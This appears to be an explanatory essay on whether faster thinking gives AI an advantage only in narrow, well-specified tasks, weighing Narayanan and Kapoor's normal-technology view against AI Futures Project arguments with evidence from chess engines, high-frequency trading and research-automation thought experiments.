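# Does Thinking Faster Give AI an Advantage Only in Narrow, Well-Specified Tasks?

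## What it means for an AI to think faster than people

Computers have calculated faster than people since the 1940s, and they now read and write faster too. A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a long report in about a second and write a reply at dozens of words a second. Some researchers expect this speed to help in almost any intellectual work. Others think it decides the outcome in only a few activities, such as chess, and that elsewhere a skilled person with good software is at little disadvantage.

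The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop the idea of a mind whose main strength is speed. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* distinguishes several ways a machine might surpass us, including speed superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* paraphrases his definition as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce the thinking of a biological brain. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's claim about an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain, which would need only seconds to read a book and a single afternoon to write a doctoral thesis. Four hours at that speed would allow 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep.

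An emulation of this kind isolates speed, because the original brain could reach all the same ideas with enough time. Bostrom treated better thinking separately, as "quality superintelligence". Speed is harder to isolate in existing AI systems. Besides being fast, they know more than any one person and make mistakes that few people would make, so a contest between an AI and a person rarely measures speed alone.

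In April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay sets out the normal-technology position, which holds that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, that people and institutions set the pace of its effects, and that speed is decisive in few tasks.

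### Reaction time, serial speed and throughput

The word "speed" covers three abilities that do not always go together.

Reaction time is the delay between a signal and the response to it. A driver who sees a brake light takes about a quarter of a second to start moving a foot. Stock-trading programs respond in a tiny fraction of that time. Such programs probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices that the Knight essay mentions. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically.

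Serial speed is how fast a system completes one chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Long division and looking ten moves ahead in chess are both such chains. Most language models also write this way. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each one based on all the tokens before it.

Throughput is how much a system reads or produces in a given time. A bus moves more people per hour than a sports car, but its passengers don't arrive any sooner. In its load tests, Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the performance of AI models, reports the output speed of a single query separately from the total output across all the queries a system handles at once. Raising serial speed can lower throughput, because one way to speed up each query is to process fewer of them together. Artificial Analysis forbids providers from doing this for its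 test traffic unless they do it for other traffic too.

Running one copy of an AI faster is a different advantage from running many copies at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates this with a search for one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they find a clever way to divide the search. Studies often mix the two advantages, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* does when it considers human-level thinking at "silicon speed and datacenter scale".

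### How fast current models are

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults reading English silently average 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Typing is slower, and 50 words a minute is ordinary.

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed the speeds of more than a hundred models in early November 2026, in tokens per second. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, which allows a rough conversion to words. The table adds a faster service that OpenAI announced in August in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

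| Reader, typist or model | Tokens per second | Words per minute (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult typing | – | 50 |
| Adult reading non-fiction | – | 238 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 67 | 3,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 89 | 4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 94 | 4,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 34,000 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 |

The most capable models on that list write 13 to 18 times faster than an adult reads and 60 to 85 times faster than an ordinary typist types. Celeris-1, the fastest, has no score on the company's index of model intelligence.

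Models take in text faster still, because they can process the tokens of a prompt at the same time instead of one after another. Their lead over people in throughput is largest in reading. The vLLM team, which develops open-source software for running models, described a deployment of Qwen 3.5 397B that began to answer 10,000-token prompts in under a second. A person would need about half an hour to read that much.

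These models have no such lead in reaction time. The quickest on the leaderboard took 0.43 seconds to begin an answer, longer than the driver needs to react to the brake light, though the model had to process a long prompt first and the signal had to cross a network. The strongest models take far longer because they reason at length before they answer, which also requires generating tokens. The leaderboard's estimated wait for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort was 348 seconds, followed by about seven seconds of writing, enough for some 375 words. That averages about 63 words a minute over the whole period, which a good typist can match, not counting time to think. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives a wait of 214 seconds, using a method that times each request directly.

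Such discrepancies are common. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, notes that "throughput", "latency" and "tokens per second" have no agreed definitions. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* records a change on 3 November 2026 to its definition of output speed, which now includes the wait before the first token. The rates in the table appear to leave out this wait.

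For most purposes, the useful measure of speed is the time an AI takes to finish a piece of work. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort takes an average of 19.2 minutes per task on the intelligence index, which includes programming, legal and office work. The real wait is at least this long, because the figure leaves out time the model spends waiting for other software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the company calculates the figure by dividing the number of tokens by the output speed rather than timing the runs.

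Companies now sell speed separately from ability. OpenAI's Ultrafast service uses Cerebras chips to run the same model up to 14 times faster than its standard service. The fast mode in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price. These are the closest existing cases to Bostrom's thought experiment, since only the model's speed changes, but the speedups are far smaller than the factor of 10,000 he imagined.

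### What limits the value of speed

To Bostrom's fast mind, running at 10,000 times human speed, a falling teacup seems to take hours to reach the carpet, and no amount of thought makes it land sooner. Feedback time is how long one must wait after acting to learn whether the action worked. It can be seconds, as when a cook salts a soup, or years, as when someone plants an apple tree and waits for the first apple. The Knight essay contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars, both of which improved by trial and error. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of improvement depended on driving in real traffic, where errors are dangerous.

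Faster machines shorten any part of a feedback time that is machine work, though they would not make the apple tree grow faster. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them run several rounds in a working day.

Tasks also differ in how clearly success can be defined. A well-specified task, such as adding up a restaurant bill, has an exactly stated goal and a result that is easy to check. In an open-ended task, such as planning a wedding, choosing the goal and judging the result are part of the work. Law offices have both kinds. The Knight essay points out that sorting requests by area of law has clear correct answers, whereas lawyers can reasonably disagree about the strategy of a court filing. Many jobs are open-ended overall but contain well-specified parts.

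Well-specified tasks often have short feedback times, but not always. A program can check a chess position or a piece of arithmetic at once and try again thousands of times. "Who will win the election next year?" is also an exact question with a result that anyone can look up, but the forecaster has to wait until the election to learn it.

Headroom is the gap between the best present human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful adult never loses, and even a computer a million times faster can only draw. In forecasting, the limit is irreducible error, the error that remains in even the best possible prediction from the available information. Where headroom exists, a fast system can use it by thinking more in the same time, though the extra thinking may help less and less. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 on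 the intelligence index at low effort, with a wait of under three seconds before the answer, 52 at medium effort after eight seconds, 55 at high effort after about two minutes, and 57 at maximum effort after nearly six minutes. Where there is no headroom, a faster system still delivers the same result sooner, which may matter a good deal to whoever is waiting.

A bottleneck is the slow step that sets the pace of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. If a loaf of bread takes 15 minutes to knead and three hours to rise and bake, a baker who kneads ten times faster saves less than 14 of the 195 minutes. Much of the disagreement about AI and speed is about whether thinking is the bottleneck. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded the book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If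 so, faster thinking speeds up nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow steps are mostly experiments on people, safety checks and getting organizations to change their habits.

### Faster than whom?

Whether AI outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with and what tools they have. A pocket calculator is far better at multiplication than an unaided person, but it has no meaningful advantage over a person who also has a calculator. Tests that compare an AI with volunteers working from memory can therefore show a large gap that would shrink or disappear if the volunteers had the tools they normally use at work.

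A stricter standard is the tool-augmented human, a trained person or team working with software, which may include AI. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a version of it when they compare AI with trained forecasters, preferably in teams and equipped with "simple automated tools". Elsewhere in the essay they go further and compare AI with people who use AI. The two comparisons could give different results. The simple tools might be a spreadsheet and a program that averages estimates, and an AI could beat a team with those but lose to a team that has the same AI.

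A team that includes the AI being tested is hard to beat on quality, because its human members can always accept the AI's answer. The more informative question is whether the humans add anything. The Knight essay concedes that in chess a human can do little better than defer to the machine.

The same team can easily lose on speed. At the rate in the table, Claude Opus 5.5 produces roughly 250,000 words in an hour, which a person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need about 18 hours to read. If someone must read everything before the work can proceed, that reader becomes the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that requiring people to approve every AI decision would usually lose most of the benefit of automation or turn into rubber-stamping. They prefer audits and monitoring, in which people inspect a system periodically and step in when it departs from expected behaviour.

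## The normal-technology position that speed decides few tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss speed in Part II of the Knight essay, where they ask whether people could stay in control of AI far more capable than that of 2025. The passage is only a few paragraphs long and depends on their discussion of intelligence, power and tools just before it.

### Power, tools and speed

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by asking about AI's power rather than whether it will become more intelligent than people, because they don't think anyone can usefully place animals, people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and technology have given them the power to dam rivers and change the climate.

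On this view, a person's abilities include what they can do with tools, including AI. A model that gets better at some task also makes its users better at it, so progress in AI need not leave them behind. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think people can still prevent AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

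The normal-technology position works only if people can keep up with their tools. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that human abilities have limits, "notably speed", and they use this to explain why machines dominate chess. In most other areas, they write, "high-speed sequential calculations or fast reaction times are not required". A landlord deciding whether to trust a tenant, for example, doesn't need to calculate quickly and can wait a day before answering.

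Their sentence covers serial speed and reaction time but leaves out throughput. An AI that reads every planning application in a country in one afternoon does something no person could, without reacting quickly or following a long chain of steps. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a follow-up to the essay, gives a partial answer. It reports that the parts of a job AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier software has already captured much of the available gain. That is plausible for an office that has had search tools for decades, but less so for work that nobody attempted before because it involved too much reading.

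Some real tasks do require superhuman speed, and "AI as Normal Technology" gives nuclear reactor control as an example. In such cases, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole system. A reactor's safety equipment can shut it down within seconds of a dangerous reading, while its operators decide when to run it and at what power. Similarly, a car's airbags inflate within a few hundredths of a second, faster than a driver could react, while the driver still chooses where to go.

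The solution works well when engineers can separate the fast part of a task from the rest and specify in advance what the machine should do. An airbag, for example, needs a rule about sudden deceleration. The solution is harder to apply when the fast part requires more judgment, as when a company defends its computers against an attacker who changes methods every few seconds.

### The two predictions

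Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in many areas AI has little room to beat people by thinking better, rather than faster, because irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They expect few real-world tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance" as it does in chess.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. The paper makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

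These qualifications rule out many apparent counterexamples. An AI that beats amateurs, or a lone expert without a spreadsheet, has not refuted the forecasting prediction. "Meaningfully" also excludes a small lead, though the authors give no figure for how large the lead must be. For persuasion, they object to studies in which people give up little or nothing by being persuaded. In one set of tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without an AI persuading them, so the normal-technology authors doubt that we can learn much about dangerous requests from such results.

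Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they have not settled how to treat some "minor human limitations", such as poor calibration and limited patience in persuasion. The two seem to deserve different treatment. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 70% chance sees about 70% of them happen, and most people don't manage this. But simple software can adjust a team's overconfident forecasts, so an AI that wins only on calibration has shown little that a human with tools lacks. An AI that wears someone down in the sixth hour of conversation, however, has still persuaded them, partly through its stamina.

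The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. He later reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

### Why forecasting might differ from chess

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander's objection by explaining that by a limit they had never meant that an unaided brain was close to perfect. They treat irreducible error as changeable, because better polls reduce it, and so does training that helps forecasters use the polls. AI research on forecasting could improve the human teams too.

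They write that in chess, "loads of computation can give AI a decisive speed advantage", while the computational structure of forecasting is "relatively straightforward". White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 sequences after one move each and nearly 200,000 after two. A player who can examine more of them will sometimes find a winning move that the opponent missed.

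An election forecast contains nothing similar. A forecaster might average the polls, check how far polls missed in past elections, adjust for recent news and combine the result with colleagues' estimates. A laptop does the arithmetic in an instant, and a computer a thousand times faster would produce the same number. Any further gain would come from finding better information or judging it better. The guide's claim is therefore narrower than the essay's prediction. Extra calculation could add little to forecasting even if AI forecasts better than people, for instance because it has read more or learned better habits from thousands of past questions.

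In a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan listed three limits to human abilities: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research). He summed up the thesis as "most tasks aren't like chess". Faster machines directly ease computational limits. Writing is different if, as the label "intrinsic" suggests, there is a limit to how good a letter can be. Medical researchers lack facts about the body that they can get only from experiments, and the Knight essay argues that the social costs of experiments on people put hard limits on how quickly anyone can learn from them.

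Writing is the least convincing of the three examples. Few writers believe they have reached the limit of their craft, and readers disagree about what that limit would look like, so it is hard to measure how much room for improvement remains.

### What speed is worth in chess

Chess players have measured the value of speed more carefully than almost anyone else. They use Elo ratings, in which the difference *d* between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

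expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%.

According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to a rating above any human's. The program Rybka passed Garry Kasparov's rating in 2006, nine years after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten him in a match. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers chess computers from 1957 to 2019, when their computing power grew by a factor of 100 million. Each tenfold increase went with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Programmers also improved the software during those decades, so the figure probably overstates the effect of hardware.

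Playing an engine against a copy of itself removes that problem. *Stockfish* is a leading free chess engine, and its developers' page of test results, *Useful data*, includes a match between two copies, one with eight times as long to think. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a gain of 218 rating points over three doublings of thinking time, or again about 73 per doubling. At that rate, a player who thought 15 times faster than an otherwise identical opponent would expect to score about 84%.

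The gain from extra thinking time depends on how much time the engine already has. In 2016, Andreas Strangmüller tested the engine Komodo 9.3 in matches of 3,000 games each, as described on the Chess Programming Wiki. *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion of his results, reports a cumulative gain of 144 points after one doubling and 277 after two. More recent tests with longer searches or stronger engines show smaller gains.

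| Engine and test | Increase in time or searches | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 9.3, first doubling | 2× | 144 | 144 |
| Stockfish against itself, from about one minute per player | 8× | 218 | 73 |
| Self-play engine, from 10,000 searches per move | 10× | 137 | 41 |
| Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17, from about one minute per player, balanced openings | 8× | 64 | 21 |

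The self-play engine in the table comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). Without looking ahead, its neural network played at 1,658 on the paper's scale. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card, the same network reached 3,251. A person examining one position a second would need nearly 28 hours per move to do as much. This is very good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of chess, because rapid calculation added almost 1,600 points while the network's knowledge stayed the same.

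But calculation can't replace all of that knowledge. A smaller network trained to imitate the full one reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches, while the full network reached about 3,114 with a tenth as many. In the Stockfish tests, better judgment also helped more when the engines had more time. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in very fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. Speed therefore explains less of computers' lead over people than a simple comparison of their speeds suggests.

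The shrinking gains may mean that the best engines have little room left to improve. When two near-perfect players start from a balanced opening, most games end in draws, however long either side thinks. Uri Blass estimated in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a forum thread from March 2026, that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubling their speed, though another contributor disputed this. Elo gains could also be shrinking because a drawn game is hard to win, even when the engine is still finding better moves.

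### Races worth two pounds

High-frequency trading often comes up in the wider debate about AI and speed, as does strategy in business, politics and war, but neither is part of the essay's argument in Part II. Narayanan and Kapoor mention high-frequency trading only when discussing the Flash Crash, and they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. Trading still fits their account of reactor control quite well.

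In latency arbitrage, a common kind of high-frequency trading, everyone sees the same news and the fastest firm takes the profit. Suppose the price of a share rises on one exchange while an old, lower offer remains on another. Traders rush to buy at the old price before the seller can cancel the offer.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange records from autumn 2015. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade, so earlier researchers could not see who had lost. These records contained the messages themselves, including the failed attempts, with times accurate to a millionth of a second.

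They found that the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had about 537 races a day. The winner most often arrived 5 to 10 microseconds ahead of the first loser, and the median lead was 46 microseconds. A driver's quarter-second reaction to a brake light takes more than 5,000 times as long as the median lead. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

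The races in an average FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about 22% of trading volume in the index. Each race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Six firms won 82% of the races in the London data. Trading firms try to stay ahead by paying for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchanges' machines.

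A chess engine given twice as long to think finds somewhat better moves, and the improvement tends to shrink with each doubling. In a trading race, by contrast, a lead of a few microseconds can win the entire profit, but a firm that doubles its system's speed gains nothing if its rivals do the same.

None of this requires an AI with general abilities. Even the quickest language models begin an answer long after such a race is over. Firms use narrow programs for the fast part, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, recalls rushing as a young trader to act on new US employment figures, and says no sensible person now expects to make steady profits that way. People have lost this race completely, but they still decide which markets to enter and how much money to risk.

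Much of the reward for speed also comes from the exchange's rules. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, so even a tiny lead matters. They could instead collect the orders that arrive during a short interval and process them together in an auction. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would lower investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. This supports the normal-technology position, because people can sometimes decide how much speed is worth by changing the rules.

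Hall is less confident that the tools will stay narrow. He describes future "deep trading agents" that would choose strategies as well as carry them out, and warns that many similar agents could react alike and make a market shock worse. He wants any trading algorithm to have internal limits on losses, human oversight and a kill switch. His proposal resembles the essay's approach to reactors, but a program that chooses its own strategy is much harder to oversee than one that follows a fixed rule.

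### Four conditions that chess combines

Chess rewards fast machines partly because it meets four conditions at once: players need long calculations, they soon learn who won, the rules define winning exactly, and even world champions have left a lot of room for improvement. Many tasks meet only some of these conditions, so meeting one doesn't imply meeting the others.

Weather forecasting takes enormous computation, because a computer must simulate the atmosphere in small steps, each depending on the one before, and finish before the weather arrives. The goal is exact, since tomorrow's rainfall is a number, but the forecaster has to wait a day to learn it. Decades of records partly make up for the wait, because a program can practise on past days. An election forecaster has far fewer past results to use, since a country may hold only a dozen national elections in fifty years.

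A comedian on stage has the opposite mix. The audience gives feedback within a second, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a joke good, and long calculation does little to produce one.

Adding up a restaurant bill meets every condition except headroom, since anyone with a calculator already gets the right total. Medical research has huge headroom, since doctors still can't cure many diseases, and its goals are often clear enough to measure. An AI might need only an afternoon to choose a better drug to test, and that could be extremely valuable, but a trial that measures five-year survival would still take at least five years.

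A task can meet all four conditions and still be too hard for a faster machine. One example is unlocking an encrypted file by guessing its 128-bit key. The task consists of calculation, each guess succeeds or fails at once, the goal is exact, and current results are far from the best possible. At a million trillion guesses a second, trying every key would still take about ten trillion years. Speed helps only when the search is small enough, or when someone knows a good way to narrow it.

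Trading races meet the conditions in a different way. They depend more on reaction time than on calculation, and almost the only way to do better in them is to be faster than the other firms.

When an AI beats people at a task with an exact goal and no time limit, its advantage may come from training on millions of examples that a computer could check, and it might win just as easily if it ran at human speed. Fast computers made that training possible, so speed can matter during training even where it adds nothing to the finished system. The chess tests separate the effect of thinking time from that of training because researchers could keep an engine the same and change only how long it thought.

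### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasized whether success is easy to check. They described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. AI had made rapid progress on verifiable tasks, and they expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. For open-ended tasks, they cited their own early tests, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

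The distinction also affects measurement. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks favour tasks that researchers can specify precisely and grade automatically, so scores can overstate or understate what AI does in practice. The UK AI Security Institute has also listed performance on hard-to-verify tasks among the limitations of current systems.

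Some verifiable tasks don't require superhuman speed. A programmer might, for example, have a week to write a small program that must pass a fixed set of tests. The argument about chess gives no reason to expect AI to pull far ahead of a skilled programmer at this task, but the 2026 distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks places it among those where AI is improving fastest. The newer version of the position therefore leaves room for AI to surpass unaided people at many more tasks than the original argument about speed did. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reply that the programmer may use the AI, but that does little to show what the programmer adds.

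Kapoor and colleagues also treat slow feedback as partly changeable. They agree that clinical trials may hold back new medicines even if AI speeds up drug discovery, but they ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. If these changes worked, faster thinking would become more valuable in medicine even if the AI stayed the same.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is some future discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had argued that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside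 the systems. They acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

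## The opposing position that speed helps in almost every task

People who hold the opposing position think speed helps whenever more thought would improve the result, even if the task doesn't require superhuman speed. They believe more thought would improve nearly all skilled work. For example, a landlord who has a day to choose a tenant could do ten days of thinking in that time if they thought ten times faster. They could use it to study each applicant's finances, compare the offers and rewrite the lease.

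Several of them belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at every important mental task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote it, debated Narayanan in Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). Kokotajlo described a superintelligence that would need less data than people do, and added that "there's a million of it, and it thinks 50 times faster". Narayanan doubted that such numbers would produce comparable progress, because he thinks few tasks are like chess.

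### Exchanging speed for quality

Suppose the owner of a small dairy receives a supermarket's draft contract at five in the afternoon and has to meet the buyer at ten the next morning. Allowing for dinner and sleep, she has about six hours to prepare. The contract, three years of emails, the delivery records and the supermarket's published accounts come to 200,000 words, which would take 14 hours to read at an ordinary pace. So she reads the contract, skims a few emails and picks a price that feels about right.

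If she thought and read ten times faster, the same evening would give her 60 hours. She could spend 14 of them reading everything, 16 working out her costs and what she could earn by selling elsewhere, 10 drafting counter-offers and 20 rehearsing answers to whatever the buyer might say. She might find a clause that makes her pay for unsold cheese, and she would know from her sums when to walk away. In the meeting, a six-second pause would give her a minute to consider each offer. The buyer would probably think she was cleverer than other suppliers, although she had only had more time.

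Ten assistants could split the reading, but they would help less with the drafts. Each draft corrects the one before, so drafting depends on serial speed.

The dairy owner would gain less from her later hours than from her earlier ones, just as GPT-6 Astra gained less and less from thinking longer on the intelligence index. She also couldn't learn some facts however long she prepared, such as the highest price the buyer is allowed to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that an ordinary owner with an AI assistant might find the clause about unsold cheese in a minute. That would remove much of the fast thinker's lead in reading, but the ordinary owner would still have only six hours to decide what to do about the clause.

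*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* is an essay about a sealed room, borrowed from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*, in which a year passes for every day outside. Its author concludes that most people would have little use for the room, except in contests where being first is worth a lot of money. An investment fund could send its analysts in for a year of research and have the results the next day. A software company could send in programmers to fix a year's backlog of bugs, though it would still have to test the repairs outside.

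### Whether the limit lies at human level

Extra thinking is valuable only where there is room to improve, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people with tools have little room left in forecasting and persuasion. Scott Alexander answered them in section 3B of AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He accepts that some fields contain error that nobody can remove, but sees no reason to think people have already removed the rest.

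Alexander argues that there is no such thing as "the human level". The best player in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, who loses to later champions. Methods also improve. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting with formal statistics, which let him identify "superforecasters" who beat the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting website Metaculus developed better ways of weighting many people's predictions. Alexander argues that an observer in 1980 would have wrongly taken professional pundits for the limit of human forecasting, and that an observer in 2010 would have made the same mistake about individual superforecasters.

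However, we can't tell from a run of broken records how far away the limit is. A reader commenting on the essay noted that athletes' records tend to fall by smaller and smaller margins. If one generation takes four seconds off the record for a mile, and each later generation takes off half as much as the one before, the record keeps falling forever but never by more than eight seconds in total. Alexander acknowledges that there may not be much room left in forecasting, and he concedes in a footnote that the limits "could be anywhere", including exactly where people are now. He gives a good reason not to assume that people are at the limit, but he doesn't estimate how far from it they are.

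In the Bankless debate, Kokotajlo proposed estimating how close people are to the ceiling on a task by looking at how much their skill varies. If performers bunch together at the top, they are probably close to the ceiling. If a few are far ahead of everyone else, it would be a strange coincidence for the ceiling to be just above the best of them. He thinks research fits the second pattern, while the world's best plumber may be only about twice as fast as a typical one.

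This is a useful test, but results can vary much more than ability does. A scientist who makes a discovery a week before a rival may get all the credit despite being hardly any better. Narayanan also saw a tension between relying on these long tails and allowing, as Kokotajlo had, that AI might end up only slightly better at writing than the best people. Kokotajlo replied that it depends on the field.

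In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander's point about evolution argued from biology, while they had compared AI with people who use tools. They asked whether he thought they would expect a time traveller from the prehistoric savannah to predict elections. Alexander had also offered improvement in human performance as a refutation, but they said it was central to their thesis.

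Their reply answers the point about the savannah well enough, but not the one about the superforecasters, who had the same brains as the pundits and much the same news, and beat them through selection, training and method. If each earlier group of experts had room to improve, Narayanan and Kapoor need some reason to think that today's teams have almost none. Their point that forecasting requires little computation isn't one, because it concerns speed, not judgement.

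Alexander doesn't fully answer their point either. Every advance on his list made human forecasters better, so the list can't show that AI would outperform people who use the same methods. The advances also didn't depend on fast thinking, since finding good forecasters and weighting their answers takes very little calculation.

Both sides say less about how long people with tools take. As software gets faster, the human part of a task takes up a growing share of the total time, eventually nearly all of it. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* predicts that this will create pressure to replace the person as soon as an AI can use the tools slightly better. A team that is as accurate as an AI could still lose its work if customers want the answer sooner than the team can give it.

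### The slow corporation

AI Futures Project also published a thought experiment about the value of speed in AI research, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compares three imaginary companies that all try to find better ways of building AI. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. SlowCorp has fewer people and only a week to work. AutomatedCorp has AI researchers who think so fast that they get 50 years of working time in a calendar year.

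All three companies have the same total amount of computing, measured in years of use of one H100, a widely used AI chip. AutomatedCorp owns as many chips as NormalCorp, but its staff think 50 times faster, so to them 10 million chips for one year are like 200,000 chips for 50 years. The last row follows from the others.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
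| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that hired rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100-years per year of one person's work | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should make progress at least ten times faster. His best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that slow staff would severely hold back a company's progress but that fast staff would hardly speed it up has to explain the difference.

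These figures don't isolate speed, because the number and quality of the staff change too. The speed factor of 50 also includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, which leaves at most about 17 for faster thinking. Greenblatt and Lifland do try to treat headcount fairly. They cut the staff only fivefold in one case and multiply it by 50 in the other, assuming that each change matters by a factor of about three.

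The inference fails in some ordinary cases. Greenblatt and Lifland mention a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing available to researchers grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years or so after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program, and the increases kept being useful. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the models had grown too. In this reader's view, researchers need experiments on models close to the largest size, and the number of these they can run has not grown in the same way.

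Economists have a standard formula for such questions. With equal weight on computing *C* and thinking *T*, it is

research output = (½*C*^*r* + ½*T*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

σ measures how easily thinking and computing can replace each other. When σ is zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra thinking is useless without extra computing. When σ is one, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *T*. The table shows what happens if computing stays fixed and the amount of thinking changes by a factor of 50.

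| σ | 50 times less thinking | 50 times more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 times slower | No gain |
| 0.5 | 25.5 times slower | 2 times faster |
| 1 | 7 times slower | 7 times faster |
| 2.58 | 2.7 times slower | 19 times faster |

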